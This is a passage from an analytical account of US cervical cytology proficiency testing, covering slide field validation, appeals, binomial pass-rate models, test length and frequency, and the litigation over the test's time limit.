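The standard error measures how far the percentage might be off because only a limited number of people have read the slide. For a proportion *p* and *n* answers, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This makes the criteria stricter for slides with few answers. If 18 of 20 readers are correct, the slide reaches 90% but fails because the standard error is 0.067. With 19 correct answers, the standard error is 0.049 and the slide passes. A slide at exactly 90% needs 36 answers to pass. Under these criteria, a slide that one reader in five misreads has about a 7% chance of passing on its first 20 answers, compared with 51% under the three-pathologist rule.

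The best evidence that experts need this check comes from CAP's own program. Renshaw, Wang and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring the significance of field validation in the College of American Pathologists*, followed more than 10,000 slides that three expert pathologists had approved between 1989 and 2004. Some were conventional smears, which the clinician makes by spreading cells directly on the glass. Others were liquid-based ThinPrep slides, on which a machine deposits a thin layer of cells from a vial. The table shows the share that failed field validation. Its ThinPrep figures for LSIL and HSIL come from Birdsong and colleagues' account of the same study.

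| Reference interpretation | Conventional smears | ThinPrep slides |
|---|---:|---:|
| All slides | 19% | 15% |
| Unsatisfactory | 51.7% | 54.5% |
| Repair (counts as negative on the test) | 58% | 76.9% |
| LSIL | 31.8% | 15.8% |
| HSIL | 9% | 17.6% |
| Herpes (counts as negative on the test) | 9.9% | 2.1% |

The experts had picked these slides as good examples, but working readers couldn't reliably recognize more than half of the unsatisfactory slides, or most of the slides showing repair, the irregular cells of healing tissue. Cancer slides failed much less often, at 4.5% for squamous cell carcinoma on conventional smears and 5.1% for adenocarcinoma on ThinPrep. The HSIL row matters most for the federal test because of the automatic failure. About one in eleven conventional HSIL slides and one in six ThinPrep ones failed CAP's standard, even though experts had agreed on the diagnosis and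 a biopsy had supported it.

The experts may still be right about a slide that fails field validation. When a biopsy has confirmed HSIL, it may be more likely that many readers are missing the cells. Field validation only removes the slide and doesn't replace the experts' answer with the majority's.

Young and colleagues (2006), in *The potential for failure in gynecologic regulatory proficiency testing*, estimated how much field validation of slides benefits people taking the test. They used answers from more than 15,000 participants in CAP's educational program between January 2004 and April 2005. Some of the HSIL slides had passed field validation, which for this category required at least 70% of readers to call the slide HSIL or cancer. The others met only the federal standard of agreement among three pathologists and confirmation by biopsy. On conventional smears, readers called 5.3%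 of the unvalidated HSIL slides negative, compared with 1.2% of the validated ones. On liquid-based slides, the rates were 4.0% and 2.2%, and the difference was statistically significant only for ThinPrep, one of the liquid-based methods.

Because every test contains at least one HSIL slide, these percentages are also minimum failure rates. With one conventional HSIL slide per test, about 53 readers in 1,000 would fail automatically on unvalidated slides and 12 on validated ones. With two HSIL slides, the numbers would be about 103 and 24. Pathologists would have failed more often than cytotechnologists on the unvalidated slides, but the two professions did not differ significantly on the validated ones.

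Some of this gap was inevitable, because a slide joins the validated group only if earlier readers got it right. The participants also had less reason to be careful than people whose jobs depended on the answer. The comparison is still useful because a program could legally have used the unvalidated slides to test people. They met the federal standard, which has never required field validation.

The first national program did something close to this. Thomas Bonfiglio of ASCP told CLIAC in June 2006 that three pathologists had reviewed the program's slides early on and that the examinees themselves had supplied the field validation. The first people to take the test were therefore also trying out its slides. Birdsong and colleagues had good reason to object, whatever the merits of their scoring proposals.

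### Same answer, different difficulty

Two slides with the same correct answer can differ greatly in difficulty. At the mock proficiency test workshop mentioned earlier, Valente and Schantz (1994) gave participants three slides whose reference interpretation was LSIL. Birdsong and colleagues report that participants gave that answer 94% of the time on one slide, 92% on another and only 66.7% on the third. Regardless of skill, a pathologist who received the third slide was about four or five times as likely to lose points as one who received either of the other two.

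Under the federal rule, test sets should be comparable so that testing is fair, but the rule doesn't specify how programs should measure difficulty. Birdsong and colleagues wanted all slides in a category to meet the same validation standard, so that one HSIL slide with 75% agreement and another with 90% would never appear on the same examination. CAP's 90% rule doesn't fully achieve this because it counts answers by group, so an LSIL slide can pass even if many readers call it HSIL, which is also in the abnormal group. CAP therefore added a minimum rate of exact agreement for LSIL slides, but two slides can meet that minimum with different rates of agreement.

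Slides in the same broad category of the federal test can still differ. Renshaw, Walsh and colleagues (2006), in *Robustness of validation criteria in the College of American Pathologists*, examined 16,948 circulating slides. They found that slides showing herpes, the parasite Trichomonas, squamous cell carcinoma or adenocarcinoma met the validation criteria by a wider margin than unsatisfactory, ordinary negative, LSIL and HSIL slides did. Birdsong and colleagues treat this margin as a rough measure of how easy the slides are, and recommend giving every examinee a similar mix.

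The test has one answer for both HSIL and cancer. One reader may receive an obvious cancer and another a high-grade lesion that is easy to overlook, yet the same automatic failure applies to both. The number of abnormal cells seems to explain some of the difference in difficulty. *Cytologic Features of Squamous Cell Carcinoma*, a study of conventional smears in CAP's program, found that the cancers readers always identified were more likely than those they sometimes missed to show over 1,000 abnormal cells and to be keratinized, or filled with the tough protein found in skin. Earlier studies found that the HSIL smears readers missed tended to have few abnormal cells, which were small and had pale nuclei.

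### Why a biopsy settles little for low-grade lesions

The rule requires a biopsy for LSIL as well as for HSIL, but biopsy is an unreliable check on low-grade lesions. Diane Solomon told CLIAC that these lesions are often temporary and may disappear between the Pap test and the biopsy, and that colposcopy can also miss them. A negative biopsy therefore doesn't show that the cells on the slide were normal.

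In comments summarized by CAP Today, CAP also objected to the rule because pathologists disagree about biopsies too. It cited Stoler and Schiffman (2001) to argue that pathologists agree far more on LSIL in a Pap test than on its counterpart in tissue. If so, the rule uses a less reliable reading to confirm a more reliable one. The rule also makes suitable slides harder to collect, because a testing program can't use a genuine LSIL slide if the patient's biopsy found nothing.

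CAP called LSIL the most reproducible category in cytology. This is hard to reconcile with the expert disagreement in the ALTS trial, or with nearly a third of conventional LSIL slides failing CAP's own validation. Perhaps LSIL is reproducible only compared with other categories. That would still be a good reason to stop requiring biopsies for LSIL, as CLIAC recommended, provided that field validation became mandatory.

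CAP wanted to drop the biopsy requirement for every slide, arguing that field validation ultimately determines the answer. That argument is much less convincing for HSIL, because a biopsy is the only evidence that doesn't come from people looking at the same cells on the same slide. Experts and ordinary readers learn the same criteria, so both groups could mistake normal cells for a high-grade lesion. They would then approve the slide as HSIL, and a reader who correctly called it negative would fail the whole test. Biopsies can be wrong too, but they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reasons.

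### Worn slides and appeals

A reference interpretation that was right when a slide entered the program can be unreasonable a few years later because the slide has deteriorated. Slides get scratched or broken, the thin glass covers come loose, and the stains fade. Testing providers told CLIAC that liquid-based slides fade faster than conventional smears. A laboratory can replace a worn tissue slide by cutting another slice from the block, but it usually can't do this for a cytology slide (Khalbuss, Pantanowitz and Parwani, 2011, *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology*).

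In *Measuring the significance of participant evaluation of acceptability of cases* (2005), Renshaw, Mody and colleagues asked readers in CAP's educational program whether each slide was fit to use. Readers rejected the slide in 2.91% of 17,210 readings. They rejected validated slides slightly more often than unvalidated ones (3.27% against 2.55%), perhaps because validated slides had been in circulation longer. They put 10.39% of the validated slides they rejected in the wrong group, compared with 1.76% of those they accepted. Rejected slides therefore accounted for about a sixth of all errors on validated slides, although they made up about 3% of the readings. Wear probably doesn't explain all the rejections. Readers rejected 45% of the unsatisfactory slides, as expected, and some may have blamed a slide's quality because they found it hard to interpret.

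A slide can decline after it has passed field validation, so programs have to keep checking it. One provider told CLIAC that it reviewed every slide and the examinees' results whenever a test set came back, and used the results to make up the sets for the next round. ASCP's program also reviewed the slides behind every failure before it reported the result. It pulled each slide and had people who didn't know the expected answer read it again. The program withdrew any slide that no longer met the standard, and changed the examinee's result to a pass if the failure had depended on that slide.

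This protects examinees who don't know they can appeal. However, the review starts only when somebody fails, so it can overturn a failure but not a pass, and a reader who gained points from a faulty slide keeps them. This probably makes the test only slightly more lenient, because a worn slide is more likely to make a reader lose points than gain them.

People who failed CAP's test could appeal individual slides. According to *Analysis of appealed cases in PT* (Lane, 2009), three pathologists from CAP's cytopathology committee then read each appealed slide without knowing the reference interpretation, the examinee's answer or one another's opinions. CAP rejected the appeal only if all three matched the reference interpretation exactly and approved the slide's quality. Otherwise, it granted the appeal, awarded the missing points and withdrew the slide from the test.

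*Appeals in Gynecologic Cytology Proficiency Testing* (Crothers, Moriarty and colleagues, 2009) analyzed the appeals from 2006, when 9,643 people took CAP's first test and 94% passed. Of the 589 who failed, 155 appealed, challenging 86 slides between them. CAP granted 45 of these appeals, on 21 slides, and 43 people moved from a fail to a pass, about 7% of everyone who had failed. Most appeals came from people who had called an HSIL or cancer slide negative.

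More than 90% of readers had agreed with the reference interpretation for every appealed slide, yet CAP withdrew about a quarter of these slides. If each referee independently has a 90% chance of matching the reference interpretation, at least one of the three will differ on 27% of slides (1 − 0.9³). Appealed slides are not a random sample, and some may have been in poor condition, but the level of disagreement that CAP's own standard allows would be enough to produce roughly this result. A successful appeal also didn't mean that the examinee had been right, since the three referees never all agreed with the examinee.

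The results for high-grade slides are more troubling. CAP granted appeals on 35% of the challenged HSIL and cancer slides, compared with 9% of the negative ones. In the successful appeals, an expert who didn't know the expected answer gave a different one or rejected the slide's quality, even though the HSIL answers had been supported by a unanimous panel, a biopsy and at least 90% agreement among working readers. These results are a better argument against the automatic failure than the critics' general claim that cytology is subjective, because they concern the slides on which people failed.

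Appeals later became significantly less common. Field validation alone can't explain the fall, because CAP was already using validated slides in 2006, although Davey, Goodrich and colleagues write in CAP Today that validation produces slides participants regard as fair. Withdrawing slides after appeals and other checks probably helped. The departure of some readers may have helped too, since Davey and colleagues mention pathologists who stopped reading Pap tests because they saw too few or had trouble passing.

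### The hard slides that disappear

All these checks make the test fairer to the people who take it, but they also make it easier. A slide that 20% of readers get wrong can't stay in CAP's test, even if a biopsy proves the reference interpretation correct. Crothers, Booth and colleagues acknowledge in *False-Positive Papanicolaou (PAP) Test Rates in the College of American Pathologists* (2014) that "only the best examples in each category perform well enough" to be included.

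Their data on negative slides show how much the selection can change. They examined 420,079 answers on 9,414 negative slides from the educational program in 2000–2005 and the proficiency test in 2006–2011. The first two columns below, calculated from their counts, show the share of answers on each type of negative slide. The last shows how often people taking the proficiency test wrongly called each type HSIL or cancer.

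| Type of negative slide | Share of answers, education 2000–2005 | Share of answers, test 2006–2011 | Called HSIL or cancer on the test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary negative | 49.9% | 37.6% | 1.4% |
| Candida (yeast) | 14.5% | 30.5% | 0.4% |
| Trichomonas | 25.2% | 22.5% | 0.7% |
| Herpes | 5.0% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| Repair | 4.7% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| Atrophic vaginitis | 0.6% | almost none | too few to tell |

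Slides showing repair, which readers were most likely to mistake for a serious lesion, accounted for one answer in 21 in the educational program but only about one in 230 on the test. The share of answers on slides with Candida, which caused the fewest of these false alarms, doubled. Atrophic vaginitis, an inflammation that accompanies thinning of the vaginal lining after menopause, almost disappeared from the test, with five answers in six years. Crothers and colleagues explain that it was difficult to get 90% agreement on slides of this condition. CAP may have had other reasons for changing the rest of the mix, since the earlier slides had also passed field validation.

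Overall, test takers called 0.9% of negative slides HSIL or cancer. With the educational program's mix of slides, the same error rates for each type would have produced about 1.2%. The test's easier mix therefore made readers look about a quarter less prone to this kind of false alarm.

The same thing presumably happens to HSIL slides, where it matters more. In ordinary work, readers tend to miss slides with a handful of small, pale abnormal cells, and field validation would tend to remove these slides. A reader who recognizes florid lesions but regularly overlooks sparse ones could do well on the slides that remain. CAP's test can identify someone who makes mistakes that nearly all colleagues avoid, but it provides much less evidence about mistakes that many colleagues share.

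Programs should not put all the difficult slides back. When masked experts can't agree whether a slide shows LSIL or HSIL, programs have no sound basis for marking either answer wrong. But some slides are difficult only because the abnormal cells are hard to find. Once someone points the cells out, experts agree on what they are, and a biopsy supports the diagnosis. The percentage of readers who get a slide right doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of slide, so CAP's 90% rule excludes both.

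A program could find out why readers missed a lesion by asking them to look again with the cells marked. If they then gave the reference interpretation, that would suggest the cells were hard to find, and the slide would be a fair test of a skill that patients depend on. Including a few such slides would make more people fail, which would be hard to defend as long as readers automatically fail for missing one HSIL slide.

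## What ten slides can and cannot show

Ten slides would be a small sample of a reader's work even if every slide had a perfectly reliable reference interpretation. *Competency assessment and proficiency testing* (Davey et al., 2000) describes the goal of a proficiency test as judging a person's ability beyond the particular slides on the test. How well ten answers can do this is partly a question of probability, and both the test's critics and the government have used the same simple model to answer it.

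### The odds of passing

The model treats each slide as a separate trial, like the toss of a weighted coin. A reader has the same chance *p* of getting any slide right, and passes with at least nine right out of ten:

P(pass) = *p*¹⁰ + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance of ten correct answers. The second is the chance of exactly one error, which can fall on any of the ten slides. For a reader who gets 80% of slides right, the terms are 11% and 27%, so this reader passes 38% of the time. On a 20-slide test a reader can make two errors and still pass, and the formula gains a third term:

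P(pass) = *p*²⁰ + 20*p*¹⁹(1 − *p*) + 190*p*¹⁸(1 − *p*)²

In its 2009 comments, which CAP Today summarized, CAP called a reader with 80% accuracy incompetent and one with 95% accuracy competent. On a ten-slide test, the incompetent reader passes 38% of the time (a false pass) and the competent one fails 9% of the time (a false failure). With 20 slides, false passes fall to about 20%, but false failures fall only to 8%.

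George Nagy, who headed the pathology section at New York State's public health laboratory, had published similar calculations with D. N. Collins in 1991. *Proficiency Testing in Cytopathology*, a presentation by O'Leary, a pathologist at the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology, reproduces their results for tests of 10 to 40 slides. The table below uses the same formula and adds tests of 60 and 100 slides.

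**Chance of passing with a 90% pass mark**

| Slides | 80% accurate | 85% accurate | 90% accurate | 95% accurate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 38% | 54% | 74% | 91% |
| 20 | 21% | 40% | 68% | 92% |
| 40 | 8% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 60 | 3% | 18% | 61% | 97% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 58% | 99% |

A longer test helps separate readers well below the pass mark from readers well above it, but a reader whose accuracy is exactly 90% fails more often as the test gets longer. In 2009, CMS cited Nagy and Collins for the claim that going from 10 slides to 20 would not substantially change a competent reader's chance of failing, and said they had assumed a competent reader was right 90% of the time. At that accuracy, the chance of failing rises from 26% to 32%. The claim holds much better for CAP's competent reader, so it depends on how good a reader has to be to count as competent, which the regulation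 does not specify.

If a reader gets nine slides out of ten right, the 90% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 61% to 99%. That range includes both readers too inaccurate to be trusted with Pap tests and readers who rarely make a mistake. Even a weak reader, with 74% accuracy, would get all ten slides right about one time in twenty.

### What the retests add

A reader who fails takes another ten-slide test, then up to two 20-slide tests if the failures continue. If accuracy stays the same throughout, the 80% reader has a 38% chance of passing the first test, a 61% chance of passing by the second, 69% by the third and 75% by the fourth. About three in five of these weak readers therefore avoid a second failure, so nobody has to re-examine their slides that year.

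The retests are much better at protecting competent readers. Only about 7 in 1,000 readers with 95% accuracy would fail the first two tests, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 would fail three and have to stop reading slides.

The chance that a reader who fails is weak also depends on how common weak readers are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 readers have 80% accuracy and the other 950 have 95%.

| Result | Weak readers (of 50) | Competent readers (of 950) | Share who are weak |
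|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fail the first test | 31 | 82 | 28% |
| Fail the first two | 19 | 7 | 73% |
| Fail the first three | 15 | about 0.5 | 97% |

Most people who fail the first test are competent, because competent readers far outnumber weak ones. A third failure is strong evidence that a reader is weak. But about 35 of the 50 weak readers are still reading patients' slides, because the retests that clear unlucky competent readers also give weak ones more chances to pass.

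Each retest is scored separately, which is part of the problem. A reader who gets seven out of ten slides right and then nine out of ten passes, although the combined score is only 16 out of 20, or 80%. Adding the two scores would have shown this without requiring more slides.

### Where the model departs from the real test

The simple model deducts ten points for every error, but the scoring tables deduct only five for many errors. If every error lost five points, a reader with 80% accuracy could make two errors on a ten-slide test and still pass, and would pass 68% of the time. That reader's true pass rate lies between the simple model's 38% and this 68%, depending on which errors the reader tends to make, unless many of them are high-grade slides called negative.

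The automatic failure for calling an HSIL slide negative fails slightly more additional competent readers than weak ones, per hundred of each, if both spread their errors evenly over all kinds of slide. Suppose a test has one HSIL slide, and a reader who gets it wrong always calls it negative. The rule then also fails readers whose only error is on that slide. The chance of failing rises from 8.6% to 11.8% for a reader who is right on 95% of slides, and from 62% to 65% for one who is right on 80%.

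The case for the rule is stronger when a reader's errors are not spread evenly across categories. On a test with one HSIL slide, a reader who misses one high-grade lesion in five but makes no other mistakes would always pass without the extra penalty and would fail 20% of the time with it. A total score can hide a dangerous weakness in one category. The extra penalty is a crude way to look for that weakness, because one slide gives very little evidence of how often a reader misses such lesions. Showing with 95% confidence that a reader misses fewer than one in twenty would take a test with 59 HSIL slides, all read correctly.

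The model also treats every slide as equally difficult, but difficulty varies widely even among slides in the same category. A reader who would get 95% of slides right in an easy set and 85% in a hard one has a 91% chance of passing with the easy set and a 54% chance with the hard one.

Errors may not be independent either. Someone who has never learned to recognize small, pale abnormal cells will tend to misread all the slides that contain them. If field validation has removed those slides, a longer test will not reveal the weakness.

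Finally, accuracy may change between attempts. Remedial training or practice with the test itself might raise it. CMS noted, citing Nagy and Collins, that experienced examinees have a better chance of passing than first-time examinees. It also conceded that it could not calculate the test's real statistical power, because the examinees and slide sets vary, the scoring has more than two outcomes, and it lacked actual performance data. The model's percentages are therefore rough guides. They are good enough to show that ten slides can't reliably sort readers, but 38% is not a measured pass rate for weak readers.

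### When chance explains the failures

In recent years, 2% to 3% of people have failed on their first attempt. For 2023, CMS's *Cytology Proficiency Test Results* lists 204 failures among 8,869 people, or 2.3%. The simple model would produce this rate if every reader had the same accuracy, about 97.6%. The 204 people who failed would then be no worse than their colleagues, and retraining them would help no more than retraining anyone else.

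But the failure rate would also be 2.3% if 2% of readers had 80% accuracy and the rest had 98.4%. More than half the people who failed would then be weak readers. We can't distinguish these two situations from the failure rate alone.

The retests can help distinguish a group of equally good readers from a mixed one. If all readers were equally good, those who failed the first test would fail the second at the same 2.3% rate as everyone who took the first. In the mixed group, about 35% of those who failed once would fail again.

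*Final 2005 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results* reports that in the first national year, 7% of cytotechnologists failed the first test, but only 4% of those who took the second test failed it. This gives no sign of a large group of weak cytotechnologists, and most of the first failures may have been due to bad luck, doubtful slides or unfamiliarity with the test. Primary screening pathologists failed far more often, at 33% on the first test and 34% on the second. The model predicts such rates if everyone in the group had about 88% accuracy. A failure in that group is therefore better evidence of a real problem than a failure by a cytotechnologist. The comparison is a little uncertain because 24 of the 156 primary screening pathologists who failed the first test did not take the second, and they may have been among the weakest.

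Evidence from Britain is similar. Gifford, Green and Coleman (1997), in *Evaluation of proficiency testing as a method of assessing competence*, reported 971 tests of cervical smear readers over seven rounds, with a pass rate of 96.4%. O'Leary describes the test as ten slides in two hours, with a single miss meaning failure. Sixty-three people took part in every round, and seven readers who had passed six times missed an abnormal smear on the seventh. Gifford and colleagues concluded that even the most competent screeners can miss an abnormal smear. Under the model, such misses are to be expected. If all 63 had been equally good, with a 96.4% chance of passing each time, about 13 would have failed exactly one of the seven rounds.

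Repeated failures are much harder to explain by bad luck. A reader with the same 96.4% chance of passing each round would fail at least two rounds out of three only about 0.4% of the time. Three readers in the British program missed abnormal smears in two of three rounds, and O'Leary reports that all three chose to retire. He reasonably concluded that such testing can remove really poor performers. But it did so through repeated rounds, and the organizers would have learned much less from any single one.

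### Nagy's case for a long test at the start

In June 2006, Nagy told the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee that the ten-slide test lacked the power to tell competent readers from incompetent ones. He thought false passes were the more serious problem, because an incompetent reader who passes goes on screening patients' slides until the next cycle, whereas a competent reader who fails will very probably pass the retest. His main aim was to detect weak readers, re-educate them and test them again.

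Nagy proposed testing pathologists and cytotechnologists on 40 to 60 slides when they enter practice, with further testing every five to ten years. Many professional boards recertify their members at such intervals, and Nagy held that the ability to screen slides does not decline over time. The same year, he and Louise Newton argued more broadly for redesigning the test in a journal article, *Cytopathology proficiency testing* (2006). Their follow-up, *Review of Penner's criteria for proficiency testing in cytopathology* (2007), revised an older list of six requirements for such tests and added validity and reliability.

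The present ten-slide test does worst on reliability, meaning how consistently it gives the same result when repeated. If a reader who classifies 80% of slides correctly took the test twice, the two pass/fail results would agree only 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin flips. With 60 slides per test, they would agree 94% of the time.

Nagy's ranking of the two errors seems right if one thinks of patients. A reader who missed one in five abnormal slides while working at the legal maximum would miss about one a day, and a false pass lets this continue for another year. A false failure usually means two more hours and some worry for a competent reader.

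But he probably underestimated the harm from false failures. Bonfiglio of ASCP told the same meeting that relatively few examinees truly fail, and that more stop reading Pap tests after failing the first set. If most first failures are bad luck, some of the people who stop were good at the work. A longer test would help here too, because a competent reader has only a 3% chance of failing a 60-slide test.

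### The objections to 40 or 60 slides

Several committee members worried about the logistics for testing programs and about covering for staff away from their microscopes. At the current pace of ten slides in two hours, 60 slides would take 12 hours. In 2009 CMS said it had considered more than 20 slides but that this would add cost and burden "with no established benefit". That is hard to accept, because the calculation CMS used to justify 20 slides also shows a large benefit from 40. Nobody had demonstrated the benefit of either number in practice.

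Giving the long test less often removes part of the logistical objection, because laboratories would lose no more time over a career. Forty slides every five years averages eight a year, and 60 every ten years averages six, compared with ten a year now. The remaining difficulties are that the time would come all at once, which is hardest for a small laboratory with one or two readers, and that programs would have to put together much larger sets.

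Solomon, the workgroup's chair, called Nagy's idea theoretically appealing but said that two 20-slide tests within six years would have the same mathematical effect. That is true only if someone adds the two scores together. If readers must pass each test separately, two short tests are a little stricter on weak readers, since an 80% reader would pass both at the first attempt 4% of the time, compared with 8% for one 40-slide test. But 15% of competent readers would fail at least one of the short tests, compared with 5% on the single test. A weak reader who passes the first test would also keep working for years before the second, and retests would give those who fail more chances.

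Solomon's workgroup also favored 20 slides because a longer test makes it harder to work out answers by elimination.

### How often to test

Much of this argument depends on whether readers get worse with time. Birdsong and colleagues found no evidence that screening skills deteriorate after a year and recommended testing most readers every five years. They contrasted cytology with instrument-based tests, where a new batch of chemicals can change the results. CAP agreed that no published data supported annual testing, but added that nobody could now study longer intervals, because every reader takes the test each year and presumably prepares for it.

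In 1978, before the national program, New York changed from annual to biennial testing. Howerton of the CDC told the committee that failure rates did not change significantly. This is some evidence for a longer interval, but it covers only a change from one year to two, not to ten years.

Suppose a reader's skill declines to 80% at a random point between tests. Under the annual ten-slide test, it would take about two years on average before the reader failed twice in the same cycle and colleagues had to start re-examining the slides. Under a 60-slide test every five years, the average wait for the next test would be two and a half years, and the reader would almost certainly fail it, so the two schemes are about equally quick. A ten-year interval would double the average wait to five years, which is hard to justify without confidence that skills last. For readers who are weak from the start,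 a long test at entry is clearly better because it would catch nearly all of them before they had read many patients' slides.

Calculations for a single test leave out the benefit of repeating it annually. A weak reader may pass once by luck but is unlikely to do so every year. The next table covers six years and again assumes that each reader's accuracy never changes. It applies the present rule that a reader must stop after three failures in a row, and it assumes 20 slides for every retest.

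| Scheme | Weak reader (80%) has to stop at least once | Competent reader (95%) fails at least one initial test |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 slides every year (present rule, with a 10-slide first retest) | 89% | 42% |
| 20 slides every two years | 88% | 21% |
| 20 slides every three years | 75% | 15% |

The annual test eventually catches most weak readers, but four in ten competent readers also fail it at some point. Twenty slides every two years would catch about as many weak readers and fail half as many competent ones. The three-year interval that the committee recommended along with Model X would fail fewer competent readers, but a quarter of the weak ones would go six years without having to stop.

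### The figure of 100 slides

CAP said in its comments that a proper measurement of competence needs at least 100 slides "to achieve a 90 percent confidence interval". This makes little sense as written, because one can calculate a 90% confidence interval for any number of slides, and the number only affects the interval's width. CAP probably meant an interval of about five percentage points either way. For a reader with 90% accuracy, the usual formula for the half-width is 1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1/*n*), where *n* is the number of slides. It gives five points for about 97 slides and nearly 16 points for ten.

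So 100 slides is a fair estimate of the number needed to measure a reader's accuracy to within five points. But a licensing test only has to separate readers who are good enough from those who are not, and 60 slides would do this with about 3% errors in each direction for CAP's two examples. CAP used the 100-slide figure to argue against mandatory testing, not to ask for a longer test. It acknowledged that such large sets are impractical, and it objected that even a four-hour test every two years was too disruptive.

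CMS may be able to get close to that number more cheaply by pooling each reader's scores over several years. It already keeps the scores in a database, the Cytology Personnel Records System, which it set up partly to monitor individual performance. Under the present rules, a reader who gets eight of the ten slides right each year and then nine on the retest passes five years in a row, despite getting only 85 of 100 slides right. If CMS judged readers on their first attempts over the past five years, it would have a 50-slide test without sending out any more slides. With a 90% pass mark, about 5% of readers with 80% accuracy would pass and about 4% of those with 95% accuracy would fail. New readers would have to wait five years for a full result, so a pooled score could not replace a long test at entry. Pooling would also count old mistakes against readers who had since improved, although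 CMS could reduce this by giving recent years more weight.

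## How test conditions differ from ordinary work

Pooling several years' scores would show more precisely how well someone reads test slides, but patients depend on how well that person reads at work, where conditions differ.

| | Ordinary work | The test |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal slides | About 5% | 30% to 60% |
| Time per slide | 4.8 minutes on average at the legal maximum | Up to 12 minutes |
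| Slides and forms | The laboratory's own | Slides from elsewhere and the program's answer form |
| Help from colleagues and reference works | Available | Forbidden, but most pathologists may see a cytotechnologist's marks and answers |
| Patient's history | Often available | Only what the program supplies |
| Computer-guided screening | Routine in a growing number of laboratories by 2006 | Not available |

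The first two differences probably make lesions easier to find on the test, while most of the others make the test harder than work.

### Many more lesions than usual

The 5% figure for ordinary work seems about right. *Patterns of cervical cytological abnormalities according to the Human Development Index*, a study from Brazil, cites rates of 4.3% for the United States and 5.9% for England. The 30% minimum for the test presumably counts the required unsatisfactory slide, because the rule guarantees only one LSIL slide and one HSIL slide in each set.

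A short test with the ordinary mix of slides would be nearly useless. If 5% of slides were abnormal, about 60% of ten-slide sets would contain no abnormal slide, and someone who called every slide negative would get full marks on them. A set would need about 60 slides to contain three abnormal ones on average. The Health Care Financing Administration, which later became CMS, gave a similar reason in its notice *CLIA Program; Cytology Proficiency Testing* (2000), saying that a test with the usual ratio would not cover the full range of abnormalities a reader has to know.

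People tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Part of the reason is how readers interpret doubtful cells. Suppose a reader finds odd-looking cells of a kind five times as common on abnormal slides as on normal ones. At work, where 5% of slides are abnormal, these cells raise the chance that the slide is abnormal to about 21%. On a test where 40% of slides are abnormal, the same cells raise it to about 77%. A reader who reports whatever seems more likely would call the slide abnormal on the test and negative at work. At work the reader should still refer a slide with a 21% chance of a lesion, but it takes more discipline to act on a suspicion that usually turns out to be wrong.

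The other part is how long people keep looking. After a long run of normal slides, a reader has learned that moving on to the next one is nearly always right, and may search each slide a little less thoroughly. High-grade lesions make up less than 0.8% of Pap results in most laboratories, according to Crothers and colleagues, so even a cytotechnologist who screened 100 slides a day would typically see fewer than one a day. An examinee knows that her set contains at least one, and she never has to stay alert through to a ninetieth slide.

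A pass is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary work than it looks. The test can show that a reader recognizes lesions when she expects them, but she may overlook some of the same lesions in a day of mostly normal slides. The high share of lesions on the test also makes false alarms more likely, so the test may overstate how often she raises them at work.

### The lawsuit over the pace of the test

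On 14 January 1993, two consumer organizations, the Consumer Federation of America and Public Citizen, sued the department over its CLIA rules. Among other complaints, they argued that the test was too slow. Its pace was five slides an hour, while the legal maximum at work averaged 12.5. The plaintiffs said this broke the statute's instruction to test people, as far as practicable, under normal working conditions.

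Their argument had some merit, since excessive pace had been one of Congress's main concerns. A reader who is accurate at five slides an hour but careless at twelve can pass the test and still make dangerous errors at work.

The department first argued that the plaintiffs could not sue because they had suffered no injury. Judge Kessler remarked that the department seemed to be saying people must be misdiagnosed, or die, before they could challenge the rules. On 29 August 1995 she ruled for the plaintiffs on the pace of the test, interpreting normal working conditions to mean the maximum work rate. She gave the department 90 days to propose a new rule, and the old one stayed in force in the meantime.

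The department complied while appealing. The Health Care Financing Administration's *CLIA Program; Cytology Proficiency Testing*, published on 30 November 1995, proposed speeding up the test to match the maximum work rate. Examinees would have had 45 minutes for ten slides and 90 minutes for twenty. This is slightly faster than the law allows in ordinary work, where ten slides at the maximum rate of 12.5 an hour take 48 minutes. CMS later counted about 760 comments on the proposal, nearly all opposed. Commenters pointed out that the test has more abnormal slides than ordinary work, that people screen at different speeds, and that 100 slides a day is a limit and not a target.

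Judge Wald wrote the appeals court's opinion, issued on 21 May 1996. Courts at that time deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. The judges found this statute unclear because Congress had written "to the extent practicable" without saying how far the test could depart from the workplace. Kessler had therefore been wrong to treat the maximum work rate as the only lawful pace.

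But the judges didn't accept the department's rule either. In 1992 the department had said little more than that it was adopting Maryland's time limits, and that these would be fair nationally and let people work at their normal pace. The court called this "simply too terse" to justify testing at less than half the maximum work rate. An official gave a fuller explanation during the lawsuit. Wald thought it might have been enough if it had come in time, but a court could consider only the reasons on record when the agency made the rule. The department had to explain the original time limit properly or finish making a new rule.

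It chose to explain. Carlyn Collins of the CDC set out the reasons in a memorandum dated 1 September 1998, and the Health Care Financing Administration published it on 17 March 2000 when it withdrew the 45-minute proposal. Collins gave three main reasons:

- abnormal slides take longer to evaluate, and the test contains far more of them;
- 100 slides a day is an absolute maximum, and many people work more slowly;
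- examinees face unfamiliar stains and forms, and are anxious.

The first reason, which Collins considered the most important, can't justify the time limit by itself. At the maximum work rate, a slide takes 4.8 minutes on average. A test with 60% abnormal slides would fill the two hours only if each abnormal slide took about 17 minutes and each normal one about four. With 30% abnormal slides, each abnormal slide would have to take more than half an hour. The second reason makes the limit much more plausible, because for someone who normally reads 60 slides in eight hours, abnormal slides would only have to take two to three times as long as normal ones.

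Two hours is also only a limit, and a fast reader can finish early. The department was probably right that 45 minutes would have been too short for many careful people. It would have been strange to punish them for working slower than a maximum rate that Congress had ordered to keep others from rushing. Still, the plaintiffs had found a gap in the test, which doesn't measure whether a reader stays accurate at the speed her employer expects.

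The case took seven years and did not change the time limit. The consumer groups had wanted a harder test, to protect patients from readers who work too fast. In 2006 the professional societies relied on the same phrase in the statute to ask for a fairer test, in which readers could consult the colleagues and use the equipment they have at work.

### Unfamiliar slides, and nobody to ask

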